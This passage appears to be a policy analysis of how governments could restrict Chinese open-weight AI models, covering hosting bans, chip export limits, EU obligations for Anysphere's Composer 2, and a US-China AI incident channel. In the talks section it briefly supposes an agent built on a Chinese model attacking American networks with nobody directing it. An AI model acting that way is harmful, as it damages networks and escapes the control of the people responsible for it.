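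A similar order could stop American cloud companies from selling access to Kimi K3, and perhaps make American websites remove its files. A ban on paid hosting would be easier to defend in court than a ban on downloads, because the emergency-powers law behind the 2019 order exempts "informational materials", and model weights might qualify.

An order to remove a model from websites would also come after people had copied it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies continued to spread. Thousands of people legitimately download a flagship Chinese model from its first day, and some of the sites that host such models, such as ModelScope, are in China, where American orders can't be enforced.

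Hosting bans would still have some effect on the largest models. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so its ordinary American users would lose access if every American host dropped it, but a hacker could rent it from a host in another country. The ban would reduce normal use more than misuse, although it would make attackers rely on companies that American investigators cannot easily question.

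### Entity listings and rented chips

The Commerce Department's Entity List is a poor tool for stopping releases, because it controls what American companies send to a listed firm, not what they receive from it. The department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but the company has since published several flagship models and, according to The Straits Times, offers its models through Amazon's cloud.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department put off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to its list, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心.

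Limits on computing power apply before a model exists. The American rule of November 2026 covers data centres outside the United States that use advanced American-controlled chips. AnJie Broad explains that a supplier may need a licence if the data centre gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore, counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is in China. The rule still applies when a reseller in another country passes the computing power on.

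An Nvidia H100 chip rates at about 15,800 of these units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 380 days on that many chips, and a run as large as China's biggest so far would take two years. The rule would therefore make it hard for a Chinese developer to train a flagship model on rented foreign chips unless someone obtained a licence. It's unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together.

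Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and a pending application is not enough. The rule also requires case-by-case approval for exports of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

Restricting access to chips can delay a release, as Z.ai's postponements suggest, but it cannot single out dangerous models, because it slows a model that translates Thai as much as one that builds exploits. It also gives Chinese developers another reason to publish weights, since a company short of chips can then let other hosts serve its foreign users.

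### Users

Governments have the most authority over their own offices. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and the US Department of Homeland Security's order for civilian agencies also covers outside tools built on DeepSeek's models. An agency can enforce such a rule through its contracts, but only to the extent that suppliers disclose which models they use.

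Private use is much harder to control. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China, which could have made downloading a Chinese model illegal. Even if Congress passed such a law, officials would have no practical way to find a copy on a private server that never contacts the developer. Companies that fear legal trouble would probably comply, but the law would be unlikely to deter attackers, who already break more serious laws.

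Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with a model. Prosecutors can charge someone who hacks a bank, whether they used GLM-5.3, Claude or a script. But prosecution comes after the harm, and it rarely reaches hackers whose own governments protect them.

### Composer 2 in Europe

Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, shows how these powers combine. Suppose a German software company now subscribes to it.

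China could have little effect on this sale. Kimi K2.5 was public before October 2026, so the new catalogue would exempt it. But if Moonshot later gave an American partner the weights of an unpublished model with more than 2 trillion parameters, it would be licensing a restricted technology abroad and would need approval. The partner might not get an automatic licence, since those are meant mainly for open releases and other favoured cases.

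In the EU, Anysphere's duties depend on how much computing power it used to modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company counts as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. By Anysphere's figures, its modification used about three times as much as the original training, or about nine times the threshold.

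Composer 2 may also pass the systemic-risk threshold, although its base probably does not. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2, which has the same number of active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

If that was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is probably higher, because Kimi K2.5 had more training than K2. For Composer 2.5, where Cursor's share was 85 percent, the same method gives about 2 × 10²⁵. These estimates are rough, because Cursor may count computation differently from the EU, but they are close enough to the threshold that Anysphere would need to do the calculation properly.

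Anysphere cannot use the open-source exemptions because it keeps Composer's weights private. If Composer 2 is over the threshold, Anysphere has to notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and appoint a European representative. It would have to do this without access to Moonshot's training data. If Anysphere had added only a small adapter to Kimi K2.5, it would not have become a model provider, and most of these duties would have stayed with Moonshot or applied to nobody.

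American law requires less. Even Composer 2.5 is at only about a fifth of California's threshold. The Commerce Department could try to use its supply-chain powers to stop Anysphere and its hosting partner Fireworks from dealing in a Chinese model. But Anysphere already has the weights, so an order would have to prohibit continued sales of Composer.

Anysphere or its partners can cut off the German customer, because Composer runs only on servers they control. Anysphere adapted the open model Kimi K2.5 and sells the result as a closed service, so regulators also have a company they can fine. The customer could still download Kimi K2.5 and run it privately. A German government office could prohibit both products in its contracts, but it would need Anysphere to disclose Composer's origin.

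### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can control the other's releases, so some problems can be solved only by agreement. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in the United States in late September. After the September meeting, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

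KSAT describes the channel as a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The channel could help if an agent built on a Chinese model began attacking American networks without anyone directing it. It would help less against a group such as Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike links to China, because Beijing would have little reason to report it. A notification channel also gives neither government the right to test the other's models or delay their release.

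China's commerce ministry promised easier technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). Countries that join could therefore get better terms for restricted models than those that don't.

The ministry also says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Advance notice of large open releases would be a modest first step. If the automatic licences take effect as proposed, Chinese developers will have to tell their government before they publish a restricted model. The government could then share the release date and the model's main abilities with other countries, which would give foreign testers and software companies time to prepare without giving them a veto.
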